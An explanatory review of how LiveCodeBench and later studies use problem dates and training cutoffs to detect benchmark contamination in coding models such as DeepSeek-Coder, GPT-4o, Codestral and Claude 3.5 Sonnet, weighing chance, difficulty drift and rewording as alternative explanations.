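# LiveCodeBench's evidence of benchmark contamination in coding models

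## What is benchmark contamination, and how can problem dates reveal it?

LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems used to measure how well large language models write code. Jain, Han and colleagues at UC Berkeley, MIT and Cornell introduced it in March 2024 in a paper of the same name. Every problem carries the date of its contest, so an evaluator can score a model separately on problems from before and after its training data ends. DeepSeek-Coder, an openly available coding model, scored much lower on the newer problems from the contest site LeetCode, and the researchers took this as a sign that the older ones had been in its training data.

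Benchmark contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, which includes many contest problems and people's answers to them.

### How a coding benchmark produces a score

A coding benchmark gives the model a problem statement in ordinary language, usually with a few examples of an input and its correct output, and the model writes a program. The evaluator runs the program on hidden tests, which are further inputs that the model has not seen, and counts the problem as solved only if the program passes all of them. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single program. Model outputs are partly random, so evaluators often draw several programs per problem and average the results. If seven of a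 model's ten programs for one problem pass, and none of its ten for a second problem do, its pass@1 on the two problems is 35%.

Before LiveCodeBench, the standard tests were HumanEval, with 164 hand-written Python problems, and MBPP, with 974 short ones from crowd workers. Both date from 2021, and anyone can download them.

People use a benchmark score to predict how well a model will do on problems it has not seen. Contamination makes that prediction unreliable, because a program the model recalls passes the hidden tests just as well as one it works out. A weaker model that has seen the answers can also outrank a stronger one that has not. However, exposure alone does not prove that a score is inflated. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) distinguish contamination, which is exposure to the test items, from memorization, which is the model's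 capacity to reproduce what it saw.

Test items get into training data in several ways. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a study based on a search engine for web-scale text, found that some were already on the internet when benchmark makers collected them, some were copied from benchmarks into quizzes, and some were printed as examples in papers and blogs. Contest problems belong to the first group. They are public from the day of the contest, and solutions soon follow.

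### Why searching the training data is not enough

The obvious check is to search the training data for the test problems. Outsiders usually cannot do this, because the developers of many popular models do not publish the data. OpenAI ran this search itself for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. It removed the spaces and symbols from each test item, picked three random 50-character stretches, and looked for any of them in the training text. The blog post *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* criticises this method as brittle, because it would miss a problem whose names and numbers had been changed.

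Labelling the test files has not worked reliably either. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes a marker string in every file so that developers can filter the files out. Roberts and colleagues point out that BIG-bench ended up in GPT-4's training data anyway.

Code is especially hard to match because a programmer can rename every variable in a program without changing what it does. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for solutions to HumanEval and MBPP in two public training collections, the Pile and the Stack. For each reference solution, they kept the 500 passages closest in spelling, then compared their structure with the solution's, using a tool that educators use to detect plagiarism. One MBPP solution, which tests whether all the numbers in a list are different, matched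 the structure of code in the Stack that was written for graphs and named "is_simple".

A search of the Stack found full matches for 18.9% of HumanEval solutions and 20.8% of MBPP solutions, even though the Stack had already been filtered for both benchmarks by string matching. Comparing the structure of every Python file in the Stack with the MBPP solutions would have taken an estimated 520,000 processor hours, so the search compared structure only in files shortlisted by similar spelling. It could therefore have missed heavily rewritten copies.

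Models scored higher on problems whose solutions matched their training data. StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP problems whose solutions most resembled its training data, and 22% of the tenth that resembled it least. This gap could arise without memorization if the problems with common solutions were also easier. To check this, Riddell and colleagues looked at models trained on the Pile, which contains far fewer MBPP solutions. Those models generally did worse on the problems StarCoderBase had seen than on the others, so the seen problems do not appear to have been easier.

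Rewording makes copied test items even harder to find with a text search. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on simple variations of test items. Its scores rose drastically, and the detection methods of the time missed the variations. Such copies can also turn up without anyone planting them. Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes problems from a mathematics benchmark that appeared in candidate training data in Chinese translation. Some asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. These copies shared almost no word sequences with the benchmark. Before training, Nvidia removed the copies it found.

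The line between contamination and ordinary practice is not always clear. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many reworded equivalents of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. Further training on such equivalents raised scores on other items of the same benchmark, and training on MBPP equivalents also raised scores on HumanEval. A model that improves this way has learned something beyond individual answers, though perhaps only about the style of problem common in these benchmarks.

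### The training cutoff as a natural experiment

An evaluator can use dates to identify problems a model has not seen, without searching its training data. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing new, so a problem first written after that date cannot have been in the data in any wording. Economists call this a natural experiment because the cutoff, rather than an experimenter, divides the problems into seen and unseen groups. If the groups are otherwise alike, the gap between the scores estimates how much exposure raised the model's score. The groups may differ, though, because contest problems can become harder over time.

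In March 2023, Horace He informally tested GPT-4, whose training cutoff was September 2021, on the easiest problems from Codeforces, a contest site. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. A follow-up post, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, reported that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12. The post doesn't say how many problems were tested, but a change in difficulty could explain the gap only if it happened within that same week. When prompted with a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest, with the contest's round number off by one. This is good evidence that it had seen pages about the problem, but weaker evidence that it had memorized a solution. Also in 2023, Chris Cundy reported in a blog post that GPT-4 had memorized numerical answers from Project Euler, a site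 of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing code.

Roberts and colleagues tested these observations statistically. They collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before GPT-4's cutoff and 1,378 from after it. For each problem, they counted mentions of its name or number in public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a rough gauge of how often it might occur in training data. They then used a regression to relate the share of test cases that GPT-4's program passed to the problem's difficulty and the logarithm of its GitHub count, allowing both relationships to change at the cutoff.

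Before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logged count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. After the cutoff the association disappeared, with an odds ratio of 1.000 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.986 to 1.014, which excludes the earlier value of 1.045. This is better evidence of contamination than a fall in scores alone. Harder problems would also lower the later scores, but they would not obviously remove the association with GitHub copies, and the regression adjusts for difficulty.

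For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the figure went from 2.5% before the cutoff to 1.4% after it, and the second value was not statistically significant. On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the 70-odd later problems, so the regression could not estimate an effect for them. GPT-4's training also included a small amount of data from after its stated cutoff, and Roberts and colleagues accept that some unmeasured factor could have influenced both exposure and performance. A later version of the paper, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, also covers models from Google and Meta, but they had to assume a cutoff date for Google's model.

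Yiming Huang and colleagues (2023) also split Codeforces problems by date, and found that GPT-4's performance dropped sharply on problems published after September 2021, at every level of difficulty. All of these studies used existing archives of problems. But each new model has a later training cutoff, so evaluators soon run out of problems published after it unless someone keeps collecting new ones.

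### How LiveCodeBench's authors built it

Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how LiveCodeBench was built, in the version of their paper published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their scripts copy problems from three contest sites, starting with the contests of May 2023. They take every weekly and biweekly contest from LeetCode, but only the beginners' round from AtCoder and only Divisions 3 and 4 from Codeforces. Thousands of people enter these contests, so an unclear problem statement is likely to be noticed. For each problem, the scripts store the statement, a correct solution and tests where the site offers them, and the contest date, which serves as the problem's publication date.

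Filters then discard problems that contain images, require a back-and-forth exchange with the grader, or ask for a data structure. They also discard problems with several valid answers, because the grader compares a program's output with one stored answer and would mark any other correct answer wrong. About a quarter of the problems in CodeContests, an earlier collection, had this defect. The filters work by keyword, and people only adjust the rules.

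AtCoder publishes its hidden tests, and LiveCodeBench uses them directly. LeetCode doesn't publish its tests, so the authors had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate inputs, some random and some deliberately awkward, and checked those inputs against known correct solutions. For some recent LeetCode problems, they added inputs on which LeetCode's grader had failed a submission. Grading strictness therefore differs between the two main sources. The first release averaged 59 tests per problem. The authors later cut this to about 17 to save computing time, after finding that scores settle at around 20 tests.

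LiveCodeBench also groups problems by difficulty. For LeetCode problems, it uses the site's own labels of easy, medium and hard. AtCoder assigns points to its problems, and LiveCodeBench divides them into bands at 200 and 400 points. It excludes problems above 500 points because problems that no model can solve do not help to compare models. Codeforces problems were harder than the rest even in the lower divisions, and LiveCodeBench includes only nine of them.

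| Platform | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Average tests per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | 99 | 91 | 77 | 267 | 15.6 |
| LeetCode | 79 | 113 | 43 | 235 | 19.0 |
| Codeforces | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 11.1 |
| All | 182 | 206 | 123 | 511 | 17.0 |

The ICLR version reports 612 problems up to August 2024, but its breakdown by platform covers only 511 and repeats the figures from an earlier revision (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) that ran to May 2024. The first release had 400 problems and also included nine from Codeforces. LiveCodeBench is in practice a benchmark of two sites, and its results provide very little evidence about Codeforces, the source of the earlier evidence on GPT-4.

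LiveCodeBench uses its problems in four tasks. In code generation, the model writes a program from the problem statement. In self-repair, it gets its own failed program with the error message or a failing test, and tries to fix the program. In code execution, it gets a short program and an input, and predicts the output. In test output prediction, it gets the problem statement and an input, but no solution, and predicts the correct output.

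LiveCodeBench tested 18 base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 34 instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. Base models attempted only code generation, since they do not easily keep to the answer format of the other tasks. For each problem, the authors drew ten answers from a model at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps the randomness low, and reported the fraction that were correct.

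### Choosing a time window

Evaluators score a model on problems published within a range of dates, called a time window. To exclude problems the model may have seen in training, the window must start after the model's training cutoff. Jain and colleagues list a cutoff of October 30, 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a clean window begins in November. If a developer has not published a cutoff, evaluators use the model's release date instead. This is cautious because a finished model cannot have trained on problems that did not yet exist, but it also excludes any problems published between the true cutoff and the release.

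A fair comparison of several models needs problems released after the latest of their cutoffs. LiveCodeBench bases its main rankings on the 349 of its 511 problems released from September 2023 onwards, to avoid problems that predate DeepSeek-Coder's cutoff. That period still starts two months before GPT-4o's listed cutoff and five months before that of Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral. The scores of those two models may therefore include some problems that they had seen.

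The listed cutoffs are approximate. Code Llama, Llama 3, StarCoder2 and Mistral Large all have the date January 1, 2023, which looks more like a default than a finding. The oldest problems in the benchmark date from May 2023, so this default assumes that these models have seen none of them. If a model's training data actually ran later, its scores would either fall at an unexpected date or make the model wrongly appear uncontaminated.

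Short date windows also contain few problems. Two months of contests yield about 40 LeetCode problems, and a score near 50% on 40 problems has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a low score in one window could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a fall that begins near the cutoff and persists through the windows after it.

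## What happened to scores on problems published after training?

Jain and colleagues published their first results in March 2024, covering 400 problems and 29 models. DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 33B stood out because it did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on those from May to August. According to the paper, DeepSeek released the model in September 2023, so its score fell at about the point where its training data should have ended.

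The base model behind it fell too. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May and almost none of those from September.

This second drop helps locate any exposure to the contest problems. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the developers' own paper on these models, reports using 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) in pretraining, which produces the base model, and 2 billion in the instruction tuning that follows. If contest problems had entered only during instruction tuning, only the instruction-tuned model's score would have dropped. The base model's drop therefore points to the pretraining data. Other developers' models built on the same base would then have the same exposure, as Jain and colleagues noted in their June 2024 revision.

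The fall from 60% to zero probably overstates the effect of contamination, partly because a month of LeetCode contests has only about 20 problems. Across all platforms, the same base model solved 39% of the easy problems from September 2023 onwards, so a score near zero is low even for a model that hasn't seen the problems.

### Later results for GPT-4o, Codestral and Claude

The June 2024 revision adds two more drops in scores. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems published from November 2023 onward, just after its stated cutoff. Codestral solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of those published later. Jain and colleagues do not specify whether Codestral's figures cover LeetCode alone or all the platforms. For GPT-4o and the instruction-tuned DeepSeek model, they graph the drop but give no before-and-after figures in the text.

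| Model | Listed training cutoff | Reported fall | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 33B | August 30, 2023 | After August 2023 | March 2024 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Base 33B | August 30, 2023 | About 60% in May 2023, about 0% in September | March 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 30, 2023 | After October 2023 | June 2024 |
| Codestral | January 31, 2024 | 36.5% up to January 2024, 28.3% afterwards | June 2024 |
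| Claude 3 | April 30, 2023 | After April 2023 or April 2024 | ICLR version, 2025 |

The drop in Claude's scores appears only in the ICLR version, where Jain and colleagues contradict themselves. They date the drop to April 2024 in the introduction and to April 2023 in the results, and also report no significant variation across the months for the Claude 3 models. Neither date fits Claude 3. LiveCodeBench's first problems are from May 2023, so there are no earlier problems on which a model with an April 2023 cutoff could have scored higher. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, so it cannot have trained on problems from that April. The later date would make more sense for a newer model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was tested on C++ in an appendix, but the plotted model's label, "Claude-3s", does not make clear which model it was. The two earlier versions list an August 2023 cutoff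 for Claude 3 and report no drop. Without a correction, the Claude result is not usable evidence of contamination.

### Evidence against a simple change in difficulty

These drops began at different times, each close to the model's own listed cutoff. GPT-4o's scores fell about two months after DeepSeek-Coder's, and Codestral's fell about three months after GPT-4o's. Harder new problems could also lower scores, but they should lower every model's score at about the same time.

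Several other models' scores stayed roughly level over the same months. The paper's first two versions name GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models. GPT-4-Turbo is the most useful comparison because its listed cutoff of April 2023 comes before every problem in the benchmark. If that date is right, it had seen none of the problems, and its level scores suggest that the problems did not become much harder. But Jain and colleagues judged the scores from graphs and report no statistical test. In March 2024 they wrote only that they saw no "drastic" variation, particularly compared with the DeepSeek models.

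The DeepSeek drop also appears in LiveCodeBench's other three tasks. Self-repair adds little evidence, because a problem counts as solved if either the first program or the repaired one passes, so a drop in code generation also lowers the self-repair score. Test output prediction and code execution are more informative. Neither task runs the model's own program on hidden tests, so flaws in those tests cannot explain the drop.

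A model could do well on both of these tasks from memory. For test output prediction, LiveCodeBench takes example inputs from LeetCode's problem statements, which also show the correct outputs, so a model that remembered the statement could answer without working anything out. For code execution, it uses programs that people had submitted to LeetCode. But all of these tasks draw on the same contests, so a change in the problems themselves could affect them all. That makes the agreement between tasks weaker evidence of contamination than the drops coming at different dates.

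### Why did AtCoder scores stay level?

Jain and colleagues found that every model's scores on AtCoder problems were fairly stable from month to month, except possibly in May and June 2023. This is puzzling because AtCoder's contests are also public, so a model trained on everything public up to August 2023 should have had an advantage on both sites.

The training data may have contained many copies of the LeetCode problems and few of the AtCoder ones. Roberts and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did better on Codeforces problems with more mentions on GitHub, so the number of copies could matter. The format could also matter. LeetCode problems give the model starter code that names the function to complete, whereas an AtCoder program just reads its input. A distinctive function name might help a model recall a solution it had seen.

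Scores could also have dropped for reasons other than memory. LeetCode's problems may have become harder while AtCoder's did not. LeetCode's grading may also have become stricter, because only some recent problems have the extra inputs from failed submissions. The March version of the paper already contains the DeepSeek drop but does not mention these inputs, so stricter grading is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4o and Codestral than for DeepSeek-Coder.

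LiveCodeBench tests only one of these explanations, a change in the LeetCode problems or their grading, and does so only indirectly. Either change should also have lowered the scores of GPT-4-Turbo and the other models that stayed level. The paper does not count copies of the problems in any training data, or present LeetCode problems in AtCoder's format to see whether the early advantage disappears. The difference between the sites is therefore still unexplained, and the evidence of contamination applies to LeetCode rather than to contest problems in general.

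### DeepSeek's own LeetCode test

DeepSeek's developers had noticed a similar pattern before LiveCodeBench appeared. In January 2024, Guo and colleagues published a test of 180 problems from LeetCode contests held between July 2023 and January 2024, with 100 test cases per problem. They chose recent contests to keep the problems and solutions out of the pretraining data. DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 33B solved 27.8%, compared with 23.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 40.6% for GPT-4-Turbo. It was the only open model in the test to beat GPT-3.5-Turbo.

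Guo and colleagues also warned that they could not rule out contamination, because DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4-Turbo had both scored higher on the July and August contests. Jain and colleagues quote this observation in support of their own finding but leave out which models it was about. The omission matters because GPT-4-Turbo's listed training cutoff is April 2023, so it should not have seen those contests in training. If it did better on them anyway, the problems may have been easier, which would also explain part of DeepSeek-Coder's drop. Alternatively, GPT-4-Turbo's training data may have run past its listed cutoff. Guo and colleagues give no monthly scores, so it is hard to tell how much this should count against GPT-4-Turbo's steady scores on LiveCodeBench.

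DeepSeek-Coder no longer leads GPT-3.5-Turbo in LiveCodeBench's results from September 2023 onwards. The 33B instruction-tuned model scored 21.8%, and two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 20.8% and 22.6%. Leaving out July and August may have contributed to the change, but the two tests also differ in other ways, including that more than half of LiveCodeBench's problems come from AtCoder.

The developers' description of their training data is hard to reconcile with contamination as the explanation. Guo and colleagues collected public GitHub repositories created before February 2023, and they state that the pretraining data includes only code created before that month. Taken literally, this rules out solutions to any LiveCodeBench problem, because all of the problems are newer. LiveCodeBench lists the model's cutoff as August 2023, six months later than the developers' own date for their code.

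Later problems could still have entered the training data. A repository created in 2022 can gain new files in 2023, and some people keep adding their contest solutions to a single repository. About 13% of the training data was not source code. It included explanatory files from GitHub, pages from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, and Chinese articles, and the developers give no dates for this material. None of this shows that LeetCode problems from mid-2023 were in the data. Finding out would require searching the data.

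To keep test problems out of its training data, DeepSeek removed files that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with benchmarks such as HumanEval, MBPP and two collections of mathematics problems. It does not list LeetCode among the sources it filtered for. LiveCodeBench did not exist when DeepSeek trained the model, so training on public LeetCode problems would not have broken the benchmark's rules. DeepSeek itself also published the warning about July and August.

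Exposure to LeetCode could affect other benchmarks that reuse its problems. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (Majdoub and Ben Charrada, 2024) tested five open models on DebugBench, a set of LeetCode solutions into which GPT-4 had inserted bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 33B repaired 66.6% of the programs, the most of the five. Majdoub and Ben Charrada cite LiveCodeBench's finding and warn that the models may have seen the underlying problems in pretraining, even though DebugBench was newer than their training data. But WizardCoder 33B, which other developers built on the same DeepSeek base model, repaired only 55.4%, while Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 70B repaired 58.6%, so even if the DeepSeek base model had seen these problems, that did not guarantee a high debugging score.

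### Results from a longer archive of problems

A later study, *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used a much larger set of 8,320 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, published between October 2011 and November 2024. It mainly examined how human feedback can help language models with contest programming, but it also tested 13 models without help and compared each model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. The table gives pass@1 for seven of these models.

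| Model | Listed cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | December 2023 | 66.7% | 59.3% | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | November 2023 | 50.6% | 38.7% | 11.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2024 | 48.5% | 38.1% | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | June 2024 | 42.5% | 31.2% | 11.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | May 2023 | 39.9% | 32.8% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | September 2023 | 30.6% | 20.7% | 9.9 |
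| Code Llama 34B | January 2023 | 16.4% | 10.4% | 6.0 |

LiveCodeBench also reports pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five programs passes. On that measure, DeepSeek-Coder 33B fell from 34.2% to 23.2%, and GPT-4o from 56.5% to 43.9%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a substantial part of the models' performance may come from memorization. Their results support this less directly than LiveCodeBench's do. All 13 models scored lower on the later problems, by 6 to 12 points. Because no model's score held steady, the later problems might simply have been harder. DeepSeek-Coder, the clearest case in LiveCodeBench, had a drop close to the average here.

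A change in the mix of easy and hard problems cannot explain the falls, because each overall score is an unweighted average of the scores on easy, medium and hard problems. Problems could still have become harder within each group. GPT-4o's score fell by 6 points on easy problems and 19 on medium ones, while DeepSeek-Coder 33B's fell by 13 on both.

These falls also seem to conflict with LiveCodeBench's AtCoder scores, which stayed level, but the two studies compare different periods. At DeepSeek-Coder's listed cutoff, the AtCoder problems that LiveCodeBench counts as old for the model had been public for at most four months. Many of the older problems in ELABORATION had been online for years, so people had much more time to copy and discuss them. The falls could also come mostly from Codeforces, since Yang and colleagues combine scores from the two sites.

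## Does a post-cutoff drop show that a model had seen the problems?

A model can also score lower on problems released after its training cutoff because those problems are harder, or by chance. Evaluators can test both explanations.

### Could the drops be chance?

Jain and colleagues graph LeetCode scores in two-month windows of about 40 problems, where a score near 40% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The difference between two windows has a standard error of about 11 points, because both scores are uncertain, so it has to exceed about 21 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Sampling ten programs per problem barely reduces the error, since most of it comes from which problems fall in the window. These estimates are somewhat too high if every window has the same mix of easy, medium and hard problems.

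The score of DeepSeek-Coder's base model fell from about 60% in May to almost nothing in September, a drop far too large to be chance. With about 20 problems in each month, the standard error of the difference is roughly 15 points, and the drop is about four times that. Even if Jain and colleagues picked the two most extreme months, chance would rarely produce such a gap.

The evidence for a real drop is much weaker for Codestral, which fell from 36.5% to 28.3%. The paper doesn't give the number of problems in each period, but 511 problems over 13 months is about 39 a month, which suggests roughly 350 earlier problems and 160 later ones. The standard error of the difference would then be about 4.4 points, so the 8.2-point fall is just short of statistical significance at the 95% level. If the scores cover LeetCode alone, the standard error is about 6.5 points and the evidence is weaker still.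 The results for GPT-4o and the instruction-tuned DeepSeek model are published as graphs, without the figures needed for this test.

### Subtracting a change in difficulty

Larger samples reduce the effect of chance, but they do not correct for difficulty drift, a change over time in how hard the new problems are. The standard correction is difference-in-differences, in which an evaluator subtracts the drop in a comparison model's score over the same period from the drop in the tested model's score.

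In a hypothetical example, the model under test scores 60% on the older problems and 40% on the newer ones. A comparison model that has seen none of the problems scores 50% and 42%. Its 8-point drop can't be due to exposure, so the newer problems are probably harder. That difference in difficulty would account for 8 points of the tested model's 20-point drop, leaving 12 unexplained.

Comparing the two models' drops only works if harder problems would lower both scores by the same amount. A model that solves 5% of the older problems cannot fall by 8 points, however hard the newer ones are. Using it as the comparison would leave most of the effect of the harder problems in the result, where it would look like contamination.

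LiveCodeBench makes the same comparison informally when it notes that GPT-4-Turbo stayed roughly level while DeepSeek-Coder fell. This suggests that drift is unlikely to explain most of the base model's 60-point fall, even though DeepSeek reported that GPT-4-Turbo also did better in July and August. However, the base model was much weaker than GPT-4-Turbo and solved few problems above the easy level, so a modest rise in difficulty could have made many problems too hard for it while barely affecting GPT-4-Turbo.

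### What before-and-after scores leave open

Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff are not enough to determine how much it gained from exposure, a gain they call "leakage." The model's score on older problems is the score it would have had without exposure plus leakage, and an evaluator sees only the total.

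Suppose a model solves 60% of the older problems and 40% of the newer ones. The older problems might simply have been easier, in which case leakage added nothing to the score. The model might instead have solved 40% of them without memory and gained the other 20 points from it. All 60 points could even have come from memory. Testing more problems would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not narrow this range of explanations. The range follows from assuming only that leakage does not lower scores and that it ends at the cutoff.

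Equal scores before and after the cutoff are just as ambiguous as a drop. If the older problems were harder, having seen them could have raised the model's score on them to match its score on the newer ones.

The proof shows that one model's average scores before and after the cutoff are not enough to measure contamination. Doing so requires outside information, either a suitable comparison model or a known cutoff date together with the assumption that problem difficulty and the model's ability to solve unseen problems change gradually. Under that assumption, a sudden drop at the cutoff would have to come from leakage. LiveCodeBench can supply both kinds of information, so the proof does not rule out using it to study contamination.

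### A stricter test of GPT-4o and Claude

Zhang and Stadie applied these ideas to LiveCodeBench, which by then had 1,055 problems dated up to April 2025. They used the problems from the 160 days before and after each model's cutoff. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, this gave about 207 problems before the cutoff and 194 after it, across all the contest sites.

Their main controls were Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which they treat as having cutoffs later than any of the problems. These models may have seen problems from before and after GPT-4o's cutoff, but they can still serve as controls because their exposure should not change at that date. A change in their scores at that point should therefore reflect a change in the problems' difficulty.

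GPT-4o's score fell by 9.0 points more than the controls' scores did, and the 95% interval excludes zero. The result held up in several checks:

- At five later dates, where GPT-4o should show no jump, the estimates ran from −5.6 to −0.6 points and none was significant.
- With windows of 100 to 300 days on each side, the estimate stayed between 8.4 and 10.0 points, though it was significant only from 160 days upwards.
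- After adjustment for the mix of easy, medium and hard problems, it was 8.9 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 16.6.

DeepSeek-R1 is a questionable control. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), a study of reworded test questions, lists DeepSeek-R1's cutoff as October 2023, the same month as GPT-4o's. If that is correct, DeepSeek-R1's scores could also drop at that date, and subtracting that drop would make GPT-4o's look smaller. This matters little in practice, because the estimate is 9.4 points with Gemini as the only control.

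Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 9.5 points more than the controls at its April 2024 cutoff. This fits the suggestion that the unclear "Claude-3s" result in LiveCodeBench's ICLR version came from this newer model. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-4o. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the estimate to 7.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 15.6. The controls showed no significant jump in April 2024, but their interval ran from −18.0 to +4.0 points, so a drop as large as Claude's is possible. Zhang and Stadie treat the Claude result as supporting evidence only.

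They present both results as a check that their method detects contamination where others have already documented it. That documentation comes mostly from LiveCodeBench itself, so the results don't come from an independent set of problems. They do formally control for difficulty, which the original graphs did not, and they estimate GPT-4o's drop at about 9 points across all the sites. If its AtCoder scores stayed level, as Jain and colleagues found, its drop on LeetCode alone was larger.

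The 9 points apply only near the cutoff, so an evaluator cannot subtract them from GPT-4o's overall score. Zhang and Stadie tried to estimate an overall correction by comparing GPT-4o with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose training ended before any of these problems appeared. They got estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 points but rejected them because the two models' scores did not rise and fall together closely enough from quarter to quarter for GPT-4 to be a good comparison.

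### Results for newer models

The same analysis found no clear drop in four newer models. For these, Zhang and Stadie generated one program per problem themselves and used DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M1 as controls. In the table, a positive number means the model's score fell by more than the controls' scores did.

| Model | Cutoff tested | Extra fall, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | +9.0 | Above zero |
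| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | +9.5 | Above zero |
| GPT-5 mini | May 2024 | +0.5 | −5.8 to +7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | +5.1 | −1.3 to +11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to +7.5 |

DeepSeek-V3-0324 is a later general-purpose model from the makers of DeepSeek-Coder. Its estimate was not significant at the July 2024 cutoff, but it had significant jumps of 7.9 and 10.3 points at April and May 2024, which were meant to be placebo dates. Zhang and Stadie suggest that the training data may have included solutions to that spring's contests, with no sharp end date. The listed cutoff may also be a couple of months too late, or the later problems may have suited this model less well than they suited the controls. Zhang and Stadie do not claim to have detected contamination.

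GPT-5's result is a reason to be cautious about the method. Leakage cannot explain a negative estimate this large, and Zhang and Stadie attribute it to controls that improved more than GPT-5 did on the later problems. An equal mismatch in the other direction would have looked like more contamination than they found in GPT-4o.

Exposure may also help a strong model only a little. In Zhang and Stadie's model of recall, a program comes from memory with probability *w*, and otherwise the model tries to solve the problem without recall and succeeds with probability *p*. Exposure then raises its success rate by *w*(1 − *p*). If *w* is one half, a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem without recall gains 40 points, while one with a 90% chance gains only 5. Two models with the same training data could therefore show very different drops.

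This stricter analysis did not include DeepSeek-Coder, LiveCodeBench's most striking case. DeepSeek-Coder's score fell much more than GPT-4o's, but the only control for problem difficulty is still the informal comparison with models whose scores stayed level.

### A separate result from forecasting

Zhang and Stadie show that recent knowledge can look like leakage. Most of their paper is about forecasting, where a model estimates the probability of an event whose outcome the evaluator already knows. They tested five models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, probably because they knew more about the world near their cutoff than about later months. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five on the same short period, the gaps nearly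 disappeared.

Outdated knowledge is less of a concern for programming contests, because the algorithms needed for a problem in June are still useful in December. For LiveCodeBench, the more serious alternative to contamination is that later problems may be harder.

In their abstract, Zhang and Stadie report a single "cutoff-localized signature", also from forecasting, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has a December 2025 cutoff. They compared its answers with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger before its cutoff (interval 0.057 to 0.124), on a scale based on squared forecasting error. At dates with no cutoff, the jumps reached 0.048 in size, and one of them, at April 2026, was significant at 0.030. The jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff is larger than all of these, but only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff.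 Because the questions tested forecasting, the result is not evidence that GPT-5.5 had seen any coding problems.

### Does the drop survive rewording?

Rewording all the problems should shrink the post-cutoff drop if the model remembers the text of older problems, but not if the newer problems are just harder.

Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword the 400 problems in LiveCodeBench's first release, changing the names, settings and test values but keeping the algorithm that solves each one. In one example, two numbers in an array that add up to a target become two weights in a list. They report that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4o showed a clear post-cutoff drop on the reworded problems.

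The GPT-4 result is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues say they chose the two models because both had shown a drop, but LiveCodeBench reported a drop only for GPT-4o. It lists GPT-4's cutoff as October 2021, before any of the benchmark's problems were released, so there are no pre-cutoff problems on which GPT-4 could have an advantage, and GPT-4o is the only relevant test.

If GPT-4o's gap closed because its scores on the older problems fell, the model had probably relied on their original wording. If it closed because scores on the newer problems rose, o4-mini may have made those problems clearer or easier. Zhang and colleagues present the scores in a graph, but they don't say in the text which happened or give a margin of error. Mistakes in the new test values could also have lowered scores on both sets of problems and made a gap harder to see. The experiment is therefore only weak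 evidence of memorization, though it is also some evidence against difficulty drift.

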